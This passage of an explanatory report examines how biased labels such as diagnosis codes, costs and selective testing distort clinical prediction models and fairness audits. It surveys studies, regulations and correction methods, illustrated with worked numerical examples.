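In long histories, a code may also refer to an event that an earlier code already recorded. Bentley (2024) describes this problem in models that predict suicide attempts. A patient attempts suicide in March and sees a psychiatrist in May, who enters the code for a suicide attempt because of the March attempt. The model's input includes the March code, and its prediction of the May code is counted as correct, although there was no second attempt. Patients with regular follow-up appointments will have more of these repeated codes, so the model will seem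 to predict suicide attempts better in groups with good access to psychiatric care.

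## What audits of systems in use have found

Hospitals and insurers use prediction models to decide who gets extra care. Outsiders can rarely audit these models properly, because the companies that sell them seldom share their data or methods. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusual access to a widely used commercial algorithm. They could see its inputs, the outcome it predicted and what later happened to the patients. They had laboratory results as well as diagnosis codes, so unlike FairLens they did not have to assume the codes were accurate.

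### An algorithm that predicted costs

The algorithm helps select patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. This algorithm excluded race and used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnosis codes, drugs and costs, to predict the cost of their care in the current year.

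At the large academic hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 percent automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling others who scored above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 with their actual costs and health:

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
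|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An audit of costs alone would have found little wrong, but at the score that guaranteed a place in the programme, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions on record than White patients. Clinic and laboratory measurements also showed them to be sicker. At the same score, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher, and they had worse kidney failure, anaemia and cholesterol.

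The costs were similar because Black patients received less care for the same illness. They cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the cause, an algorithm that predicts costs accurately will give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient.

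To estimate how many places this affected, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The team then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label:

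| Label | Black patients in the top 3 percent of scores | Share of all costs incurred by the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. But this group then accounted for less of the total spending, which matters if the programme's purpose is to save money.

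Doctors corrected little of the bias when they decided whom to enrol. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score.

### If Black patients were also under-coded

The study counted chronic conditions from ICD codes in health records, so the count could itself be biased. If the codes captured 90 percent of white patients' conditions but only 80 percent of Black patients', the 3.8 conditions recorded for white patients would correspond to 4.2 actual conditions, and the 4.8 recorded for Black patients to 6.0. The gap would be 42 percent instead of 26. The algorithm would then be more biased than the study reported, and the corrected share of 46.5 percent would be too low.

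Black patients' conditions may have been under-coded. Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions and 4.31 outpatient visits a year, while white patients averaged 1.20 conditions and 4.94 visits. Black patients therefore had about 2.3 outpatient visits for each recorded condition, compared with 4.1 for white patients, which gave doctors fewer chances to find and record other conditions. However, Black patients had more emergency visits and hospital stays, which also produce codes.

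The finding could be a product of coding if the codes captured a larger share of Black patients' conditions than of white patients', but the difference would have to be large. For Black and white patients with the same score to be equally ill, the codes would have to capture, for example, 95 percent of Black patients' conditions and 75 percent of white patients'. The laboratory values and blood pressure readings make this unlikely, since they do not depend on how diagnoses are coded.

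Laboratory values are also an imperfect check, because HbA1c may overstate Black patients' blood sugar and not everyone gets tested. Blood pressure is probably the most reliable of these measures, because clinics take it routinely. A more direct test for under-coding would take patients without a diabetes code and compare what share of each group had a blood test result in the diabetes range.

Under-coding is a bigger problem for the proposed remedy than for the original finding, because the new label is a count of recorded conditions. If 80 percent of Black patients' conditions and 90 percent of white patients' conditions are recorded, as above, and a new model selected both groups at a threshold of 4.0 recorded conditions, a Black patient would need 5.0 real conditions to qualify and a white patient 4.4. That gap would be much smaller than in the original finding, but an audit that used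 the codes would show no gap.

After the study, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked. The manufacturer then tested a label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80 percent on one measure. NIHCM, a health care research foundation, explains that the researchers judged improvements by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. Diagnosis codes therefore helped to define the new label and to measure its success. The experiment does not show which label the commercial product uses today.

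If every available measure of the outcome is biased, an auditor may reject a fair model. Mhasawade and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients and two such measures, each with errors that differed by group. A model trained on the true outcome appeared unfair when they checked it against either measure. They also trained models on each measure and found them unfair when checked against the true outcome.

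### An audit that asked clinicians

Audits can also use clinicians' judgements instead of codes. In 2021 and 2022, a team at Stanford Health Care used them to audit two models that predict which patients will die within a year. The hospital wanted to use the predictions to decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for end-of-life care. One model came from Epic, which makes the hospital's record software, and used 46 inputs, including patients' other illnesses. The other was Stanford's own and used 13,189.

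The team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient they had recently treated died within one year, or within two years in primary care. If the clinician answered "no", the team counted the patient as high-risk. The team used this method because waiting to see who died would have taken too long. Most of the clinicians received chocolates for taking part.

| Setting | Model | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
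|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic | 9% | 37% | 83% |
| Cancer inpatients | Epic | 21% | 27% | 88% |
| Cancer inpatients | Stanford | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| General inpatients | Epic | 11% | 20% | 76% |
| General inpatients | Stanford | 38% | 69% | 80% |

Clinicians usually agreed with both models' flags, but Epic's model missed most of the patients they considered high-risk. The comparison somewhat favours the Stanford model, because clinicians could see its flags when they answered. One of the two cancer doctors said he occasionally looked at its flags for patients with rarer cancers.

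The team found no differences in accuracy by sex. But among high-risk cancer inpatients, Epic's model flagged only 2 of the 22 Hispanic patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "other", and none of the 13 men in that group. It flagged about 26 of the other 83 patients, or 31 percent. If ethnicity made no difference, a group of 22 would still have so few patients flagged about 3 percent of the time, and the team compared dozens of groups. The result justifies collecting more data, but it does not establish that the model is biased.

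The team could not be sure whether the model had underestimated these patients' risk or the clinicians had overestimated it. They thought it more likely that the model had underestimated it, because clinicians had judged similar shares of cancer patients in each ethnic group to be high-risk.

Among general inpatients, clinicians' answers did differ by group: they considered 16 percent of Hispanic patients with race "other" to be high-risk, compared with 44 percent of all patients. The Stanford model's PPV was 29 percent for this group and 80 percent overall. Even if the model distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients equally well in every group, the lower rate of high-risk patients would reduce this group's PPV to about 50 percent. These patients may really have been at lower risk, perhaps because they were younger. But if the clinicians underestimated their risk, some of the model's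 apparent false alarms were correct.

Auditing a model against clinicians' opinions has the same weakness as auditing it against diagnosis codes, because both contain errors, though from different sources. In 16 earlier studies, clinicians were asked whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a given period, and their answers identified between 12 and 93 percent of the patients who did die. More than two years have passed since the clinicians in this audit answered, so auditors could now check both their answers and the models' predictions against death records.

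### What the audit cost

The Stanford audit took an average of 115 person-hours across the three settings, over 8 to 10 months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours, while clinicians spent only 9 hours answering the questions. The team thought it could repeat the work in about 75 hours, since much of the time had gone on rewriting code and presentations. For a hospital, this is little work compared with a chart review large enough to compare groups.

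Access to data was harder to arrange. An employee with special permissions had to extract Epic's predictions, and several technical departments had to work together to produce lists of each clinician's patients. When the team linked clinicians' answers in the two inpatient settings to the models' predictions and patients' demographic data, it lost about a quarter of the answers for Epic's model and almost half for the Stanford model. If the patients whose answers were lost differed from the rest, the results could be misleading.

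The team also surveyed ten staff members who would help decide whether to use the models. All ten said that results for separate groups would affect their decision. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, six named poor data quality in general, and five named lack of access. Earlier work at one of Stanford's own clinics had found that the race on record often differed from the race patients reported. These errors can hide a gap between groups by placing patients in the wrong group, even when the evidence of disease is perfect.

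### Diagnosis codes as signs of heavy use of care

In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) used their 11-question checklist to look for likely sources of bias in four models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and one from the Johns Hopkins ACG system. The questions cover a model's design, data, testing and use. They did this without running the models. They found no published study that compared the accuracy of any of the four by race or income.

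All four models predict readmission, which is an event and not a diagnosis code, so coders' omissions do not directly affect the label. But readmission measures use of care, so a sick patient who cannot get to a hospital counts as a success. If hospitals use the predictions to decide who needs help, they may underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting care.

The models also use diagnoses as inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that recorded diagnoses depend on coding intensity, so patients at hospitals that record few diagnoses may get scores that are too low.

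Some codes may reflect how often a patient sees a doctor more than the disease in question. In their checklist, Wang and colleagues cite a stroke model in which sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening were significant predictors. None is a plausible cause of stroke, and the checklist treats them as signs of heavy use of care, so the model could underestimate the risk of stroke in people who rarely see a doctor.

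Other inputs may bias the score in the opposite direction. Black and poorer patients are more likely to visit an emergency department for routine care, so a model that treats such visits as a sign of severe illness could overestimate their risk. The same patient could get too few points for diagnoses and too many for emergency visits. Auditors can identify both errors with a checklist, but they cannot use it to tell which is larger or whether they cancel out.

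A model may also receive different data in use than it did in training. The Johns Hopkins developers built their model on insurance claims, but many hospitals run it on health records. A prescription appears in the health record as soon as a doctor writes it, but it appears in claims only if the patient collects the drug. Black patients fill fewer of their prescriptions on average, so the switch to health records could affect their scores more.

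Wang and colleagues had the most concerns about LACE and HOSPITAL and the fewest about HATRIX, while the Johns Hopkins model had the most unanswered questions. These ratings are judgements based on published descriptions and do not measure how unfair any model is. The researchers argue that a qualitative review is often better at finding the sources of bias because patients' true health is often unknown. The other two audits suggest that hospitals can sometimes get better evidence from laboratory results they already have or from a short question to clinicians.

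### What the law requires

US rules forbid discrimination through clinical decision tools but do not explicitly require anyone to check labels. Section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) still listed these duties in July 2026. A court had struck down related provisions on gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the others remain in force. In July 2026 the health department (HHS) ended liability for unintended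 unequal effects under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race in federally funded programmes, though it will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI, but section 92.210 rests on a law that refers back to Title VI, so the change may still weaken it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring a check of labels. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and make the data as free of errors as possible, but it does not require them to compare the data with charts or laboratory tests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties.

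In the United States, the duty to identify risky tools depends on a model's inputs. It would cover the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied because the algorithm used age and sex, although its racial bias came from the label it was trained to predict. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, the rule sets no schedule for checking tools and does not cover automated medical coding unrelated to clinical decisions. A hospital may therefore have to look for discrimination in a clinical model but not in the software that produced the codes the model learned from. Hospitals may also get less information from developers. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* reports that the government proposed in December 2025 to drop a requirement for "model cards", which describe how an AI tool works and its risks.

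## Experiments on audit methods that allow for wrong codes

The Stanford team could not tell whether Epic's model or the clinicians had misjudged the risk of Hispanic cancer patients. Audits of real records often leave this kind of doubt because nobody knows for certain which patients were ill. Researchers who develop audit methods therefore generate artificial patients, or use real ones whose disease status is well established, and change or hide some of the labels. They can then check whether an audit detects the changes they made.

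An audit method is unlikely to work in a hospital if it misses coding errors that researchers added to the data to suit it. Success is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have built the data and the method on the same assumptions. The most useful experiments therefore test the method on data designed to violate those assumptions.

### Is the model or the label at fault?

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested whether software can tell a disparity caused by the model from one caused by wrong labels. They generated 12,000 artificial patients for each of 16 prediction tasks, including diabetes, sepsis and depression. They did this three times with different random draws, for a total of 48 runs per condition. In the control condition, they planted no disparity and gave everyone the same label error rate of about 4 percent. To plant a model-driven disparity, they left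 the labels alone but inflated certain inputs for a disadvantaged group, so that the model relied on misleading signs of illness. To imitate poor documentation, they raised the label error rate to about 40 percent for uninsured patients.

The software uses two probes:

- The proxy probe replaces the suspect inputs of disadvantaged patients with values from a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. A large change suggests that the model depends on those inputs.
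- The disagreement probe takes the average gap between label and predicted risk in the affected group and subtracts the average gap among everyone else. A large result suggests wrong labels.

It compares both results with the control run for the same disease and random draw. It then blames the model or the labels, depending on which probe has risen more, or reports no material disparity if neither has. These were the average results for diabetes:

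| Planted problem | Proxy probe | Disagreement probe |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.282 | 0.104 |
| Model-driven disparity | 0.398 | 0.112 |
| Wrong labels | 0.262 | 0.187 |

The software gave the right answer in all 144 runs across the 16 tasks. Roy and colleagues then broke two of its assumptions. When they introduced a problem in the model and another in the labels, the software reported the model problem in 21 of 48 runs and the label problem in the other 27. Each answer was half right, because the software can report only one problem.

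The other failure is more dangerous because the audit can miss a biased model. Roy and colleagues planted a model-driven disparity and pointed the proxy probe at unrelated columns. The software did not find the bias in any of the 48 runs. It attributed the disparity to the labels in 12 runs and reported no material disparity in the other 36, and nothing in its output distinguished these reports from those for a fair model. For example, if a hospital probed for postcode when the model was relying on the number of past visits, the audit could report no material disparity.

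Hospitals would also lack the control run, since they cannot obtain the same patients without the disparity. The planted label errors may also be easier to detect than real ones. Roy and colleagues describe them as flips, which would label some healthy patients as ill and some ill patients as healthy, while diagnosis codes mostly err by missing illness. Suppose 20 percent of patients in groups A and B are ill, and codes capture 90 percent of the cases in A and 60 percent in B. A weak model that gives everyone the average recorded risk of 15 percent would have an average disagreement of 0.28 in A and 0.23 in B, so the group with worse labels would look better. A model that separates ill from healthy patients well would reverse the order.

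*KAISEN* also shows that a non-significant result can be weak evidence of fairness. The software found no significant gap between age groups in any task. But the average gap was 11 percentage points, and the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more because the smallest age group had so few ill patients. For 12 of the 15 patient characteristics tested, the observed gap was smaller than the audit could reliably detect. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to each result.

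They also tested an alarm that monitors the gap between insurance groups over time. At the middle setting, it detected 40 of 48 planted changes, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three random draws, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm tuned at one hospital may therefore work badly at another. In real use, the alarm would also go off if coding changed in one group, whether or not the model had become less fair.

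### A small reviewed sample and many unreviewed records

Auditors can avoid relying on codes by having experts review charts, but they can rarely afford enough reviews to compare groups. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, get more from a small reviewed sample by combining it with the many records that nobody has reviewed. To compare a model's sensitivity in two groups, an auditor would:

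1. Draw a random sample of patients and have experts decide who has the disease.
2. Within each group, use the sample to fit a regression that predicts the experts' verdict from the model's risk score, whether the model flagged the patient, and other information such as age and insurance.
3. Use the regression to give every unreviewed patient a probability of having the disease.
4. Add up these probabilities for the flagged patients, and divide by the sum for all patients in the group. The result is the estimated sensitivity.
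5. Subtract one group's sensitivity from the other's.

Suppose a group has 1,000 unreviewed patients. The 170 flagged patients have an average probability of 47 percent, or about 80 cases, and the other 830 average 2.4 percent, or about 20 cases. The estimated sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent.

The regression can be wrong about individual patients without biasing this result. Because it includes the score and the flag, its errors average out to zero among flagged patients and among unflagged patients, at least in large samples, so both sums are still correct. An older method assumes a particular mathematical relationship between score and disease, and its results can be biased if that assumption is wrong. In one simulation that violated the assumption, its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70 percent of the time with 400 reviewed patients, and less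 than 40 percent with 1,000. The larger sample did worse because it produced narrower intervals that were still centred on the wrong value.

Gao and Gronsbell tried their method on a model that identifies depression from discharge summaries in MIMIC-III. Experts had reviewed 872 patients, and another 28,766 had no expert label. Compared with using the reviewed patients alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5 percent, which makes a confidence interval about 25 percent narrower. An audit using only reviewed patients would have needed about 1,540 of them to be as precise. Neither sensitivity nor the false positive rate differed significantly between the groups.

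The method treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so it cannot detect illness that is missing from the charts. It also needs enough reviews in each group. In a simulation with only 100 reviewed patients, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its confidence intervals were too narrow, though the other methods' intervals were no better.

The reviewed patients must also be a random sample. If experts review only patients with a depression code, most of them will be ill, and the regression will overestimate how many uncoded patients are ill. Auditors may choose how many patients to review in each group, as long as they select them at random within it. If the chance of review depends on anything else, they need to weight the results. For example, they could review one in ten of the patients whom the model flagged but who have no code, and one in a hundred of the rest. Each reviewed patient would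 then count as ten or as a hundred. This would concentrate the reviews on patients for whom the codes and the model's predictions differ, but the published method would need an extension to handle the weights.

### Several imperfect measures of one disease

Auditors who lack a reliable reference standard can combine several measures of the same disease, such as codes, prescriptions and laboratory values. A latent-variable model treats the disease as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the pattern of agreement between the measures.

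Suppose 60 patients have a diabetes code, 60 take a diabetes drug, and 36 have both. If neither measure has false positives and their errors are independent, the patients on the drug are a fair sample of everyone with diabetes. Of these 60 patients, 36 (60 percent) have the code. The code therefore captures 60 percent of all cases, so there are 100 cases.

But a patient usually needs a diagnosis to get the drug, so patients without the code are also likely to lack the drug. If 48 patients have both the code and the drug, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 80 percent and a total of 75 cases, 25 fewer than the true total of 100. If this happens mainly in a group with poor access to care, the correction will make that group look healthier than it is.

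Mbutiwi, Yapo and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity and specificity of International Classification of Diseases algorithms (ICD-9 and ICD-10)*, applied a latent-variable model to deaths from prescription opioids in Ontario. An earlier study had compared ICD-10 codes with reviews of coroners' reports for 88,500 deaths:

| | Opioid death according to coroner's report | Not an opioid death |
|---|---|---|
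| Opioid code | 388 | 37 |
| No opioid code | 154 | 87,921 |

If the coroners' reports are always right, the codes found 388 of 542 deaths, a sensitivity of 72 percent. When Mbutiwi and colleagues allowed for errors in the reports, their estimate of sensitivity rose to between 84 and 87 percent, depending on the assumptions.

This higher estimate depends more on the model's starting assumptions than on the data. The table contains three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the true death rate, and the sensitivity and specificity of each measure. The data cannot show how many of the 154 deaths without a code were errors in the coroners' reports. If none were, the codes' sensitivity is 72 percent, and if all were, it is close to 100 percent. With the least restrictive assumptions, the model's 95 percent interval ran from 71 to 99 percent, almost the whole of this range.

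Mbutiwi and colleagues assumed that errors in the codes were independent of errors in the coroners' reports because the two came from separate databases. But they also point out that a drug test done too late can miss the opioid. Both records could then be wrong about the same death, so the errors may not be independent.

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, estimated a hidden measure of health from eight measures in the synthetic care management data, including costs, chronic conditions, blood pressure and HbA1c. Predicting this hidden measure instead of costs reduced the gap in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same score from 0.96 to 0.05, though chronic conditions were one of the eight measures.

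The team also tested each measure for racial bias. At the same estimated level of health, white patients' care cost 22 percent more than Black patients'. If the sign of the estimate means the same thing for every measure, white patients also had more chronic conditions on record, which would suggest under-coding in Black patients. But testing one measure for bias requires assuming that the others are comparable between the groups. All eight measures showed a statistically significant difference, which casts doubt on that assumption.

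### Labels that exist only for tested patients

Some labels come from laboratory tests, and researchers often count untested patients as healthy. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) examined what happens when doctors test one group less than another. They compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV. Black patients were significantly less likely to get seven of nine common tests and scans, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This does not prove that doctors undertested them, because the two groups may have come to hospital with different problems.

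Chang and colleagues worked out when unequal testing makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately, and confirmed the results in simulations. If two groups have the same characteristics and the same link between those characteristics and disease, the model cannot distinguish them and ranks both equally well. If one group has a higher risk, undertesting that group creates a gap in AUC. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect in the simulations, where the gap never exceeded 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss. Gaps also grew when the signs of disease differed between the groups, as heart attack symptoms can between women and men, but doctors tested everyone based on the signs typical of one group. These results apply only to ranking, and a model that ranks patients correctly can still underestimate their risk.

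In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), Chang and Wiens propose a correction that replaces the assumption that untested patients are healthy with an estimate:

1. Train a model to predict disease using only the tested patients.
2. Train a second model to predict who gets tested, based on patients' characteristics and their group.
3. Give each untested patient a provisional label equal to the first model's estimate of their risk.
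4. Retrain the first model on everyone. An added penalty lowers the estimates for untested patients, most strongly for those who were likely to be tested, so rarely tested patients are no longer at a disadvantage.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

In one set of simulations where only 25 percent of patients were tested, the correction reached a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 when untested patients were counted as healthy. Training on tested patients alone did better on average (0.815) but was less reliable, with a worst-case AUC of 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the correction. The correction also had the smallest typical difference in accuracy between groups, though the next best method was close.

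Chang and Wiens then used real records of 5,301 intensive care patients. About 90 percent had had a blood culture, which helps diagnose sepsis, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as true. They hid some of the diagnoses by simulating different testing policies. Under one set of policies, the correction had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained with no diagnoses hidden. Three of the eight alternative methods had smaller gaps between Black and white patients, but one of these three ranked patients worse than chance.

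The correction assumes that tests are accurate and that a patient's group does not affect the risk of disease once the model accounts for their other characteristics. It does not work for kinds of patients who are never tested. When very few patients were tested, every method in the simulations left large gaps between groups.

The time and stage of diagnosis can provide more evidence of missed diagnoses. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied diseases that get worse without treatment. If doctors test one group less often, more of its patients will already have advanced disease when they are diagnosed. The method uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each patient moves through unseen stages, here from healthy to early and then late disease. A test reveals the patient's current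 stage. From the history of tests, the method estimates how many patients in the undertested group would have had a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored group. It adds these missing diagnoses to the data before training the prediction model.

In a simulation of 50,000 patients, doctors tested people with early disease half as often in one group as in the other. A standard model underestimated that group's risk, with 1.34 cases for every case it predicted. After the correction, the ratio was 1.02. The researchers also made the tests miss some cases, made the disease progress faster in one group, and removed the early part of patients' histories. These changes distorted some of the method's estimates, but its predictions remained better calibrated than the standard model's.

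They then applied the method to kidney disease in British health records. The odds of a urine test within six months were about ten times as high for patients with diabetes as for those without. For patients without diabetes, the correction changed the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. This is weaker evidence than the simulation. Nobody can observe how many diagnoses extra testing would have produced, so the comparison depends on the method's own estimate. Jeong and colleagues note that the study used UK Biobank data but not the kidney measurements. UK Biobank tested participants' blood at enrolment, so those measurements could provide an independent check.

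Jeong and colleagues tried a simpler correction, which estimates the chance that a person's disease would be recorded if they had it, and raises the predicted risk where that chance is low. For kidney disease and anaemia, the corrected model found more cases than an uncorrected model trained on recorded diagnoses. But estimating this chance requires blood tests from people without a recorded diagnosis, to show which of them have the disease. When the team used blood tests from a random tenth of the training group, a model trained directly on the results did as well as the corrected model at predicting diabetes and kidney disease, and better at predicting anaemia. A hospital that can test a random sample of patients may therefore not need the correction.

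### Recomputing the audit under different assumptions

If auditors cannot get better evidence about who is ill, they can repeat the audit under a range of assumptions about the codes and report which assumptions change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis, a term unrelated to the sensitivity of a code.

Suppose a model flags 220 of 1,000 patients in each of two groups. In group A, 126 of the flagged patients have the disease code, so the apparent PPV is 57 percent. In group B, 84 have the code, an apparent PPV of 38 percent, and the code appears on 120 records in total. There are no false codes. The auditor does not know how many cases the codes miss in B, so they try several values:

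| Assumed sensitivity of codes in B | PPV in B if codes are missing at random | Possible range of PPV in B | Is PPV lower in B than in A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42% | 38 to 44% | Yes |
| 80% | 48% | 38 to 52% | Yes |
| 70% | 55% | 38 to 62% | Uncertain |
| 60% | 64% | 38 to 75% | Uncertain |
| 50% | 76% | 38 to 93% | Uncertain |

The lowest value in each range assumes that the model flagged none of the uncoded cases, and the highest assumes that it flagged all of them. Missing codes can only make the measured PPV too low, so the true PPV in A must be at least 57 percent. The conclusion that the PPV is lower in B therefore holds if the codes capture more than 74 percent of cases there, however many they miss in A. If they capture less than that, the conclusion could be wrong.

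Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to the court risk score COMPAS. White defendants had a recorded false positive rate of 23 percent and a false negative rate of 48 percent. If enough white reoffenders had escaped arrest to make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal, the gap in false negatives would shrink only if COMPAS had flagged at least 52 percent of these hidden reoffenders. The gap in false positives would shrink only if it had flagged no more than 23 percent. COMPAS could not have met both conditions, so at least one gap would be larger than it appeared, whoever the hidden reoffenders were.

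The range of assumptions an auditor tests should include worse codes in either group. Among UK Biobank participants whose blood values indicated anaemia, 57 percent of non-white people had a diagnosis or treatment on record at enrolment, compared with 36 percent of white people. The figure was also higher in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived fifth (45 percent versus 34 percent). Jeong and colleagues could not explain the difference. An auditor who assumed that anaemia was recorded less often in non-white patients than in white patients would have corrected the results in the wrong direction.

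### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in the evidence they need:

| Method | What it needs | What it corrects | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KAISEN*'s two probes | The right list of suspect inputs and a control without the disparity | Nothing, but it suggests a cause | Bias from inputs not on the list, or two causes at once |
| Semi-supervised audit | A random sample of expert-reviewed patients in each group | Errors from using codes as the yardstick | Illness missing from the evidence that experts review |
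| Latent-variable model | Several measures with independent errors, or outside evidence of their accuracy | Errors specific to one measure | Patients whom all the measures miss for the same reason |
| Correction for selective testing | A record of who was tested, including some patients of every kind | Untested patients counted as healthy | Disease in kinds of patients who are never tested |
| Hidden Markov model | Repeated tests, the stage at diagnosis and a well-monitored group | Later diagnosis in the undertested group | Cases that doctors miss even in the well-monitored group |
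| Sensitivity analysis | A plausible range for the accuracy of the codes | Nothing, but it shows which conclusions are robust | Which value in the range is true |

A sensitivity analysis takes almost no effort and can show how much more evidence an auditor needs. In the example above, the auditor only needs to know whether the codes in group B capture more than 74 percent of cases. If they capture 85 percent, a random sample of about 570 patients from B would contain about 80 cases, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the codes' sensitivity would run from roughly 77 to 93 percent. The auditor could then confirm that the model's PPV is lower in B without reviewing any charts from A.
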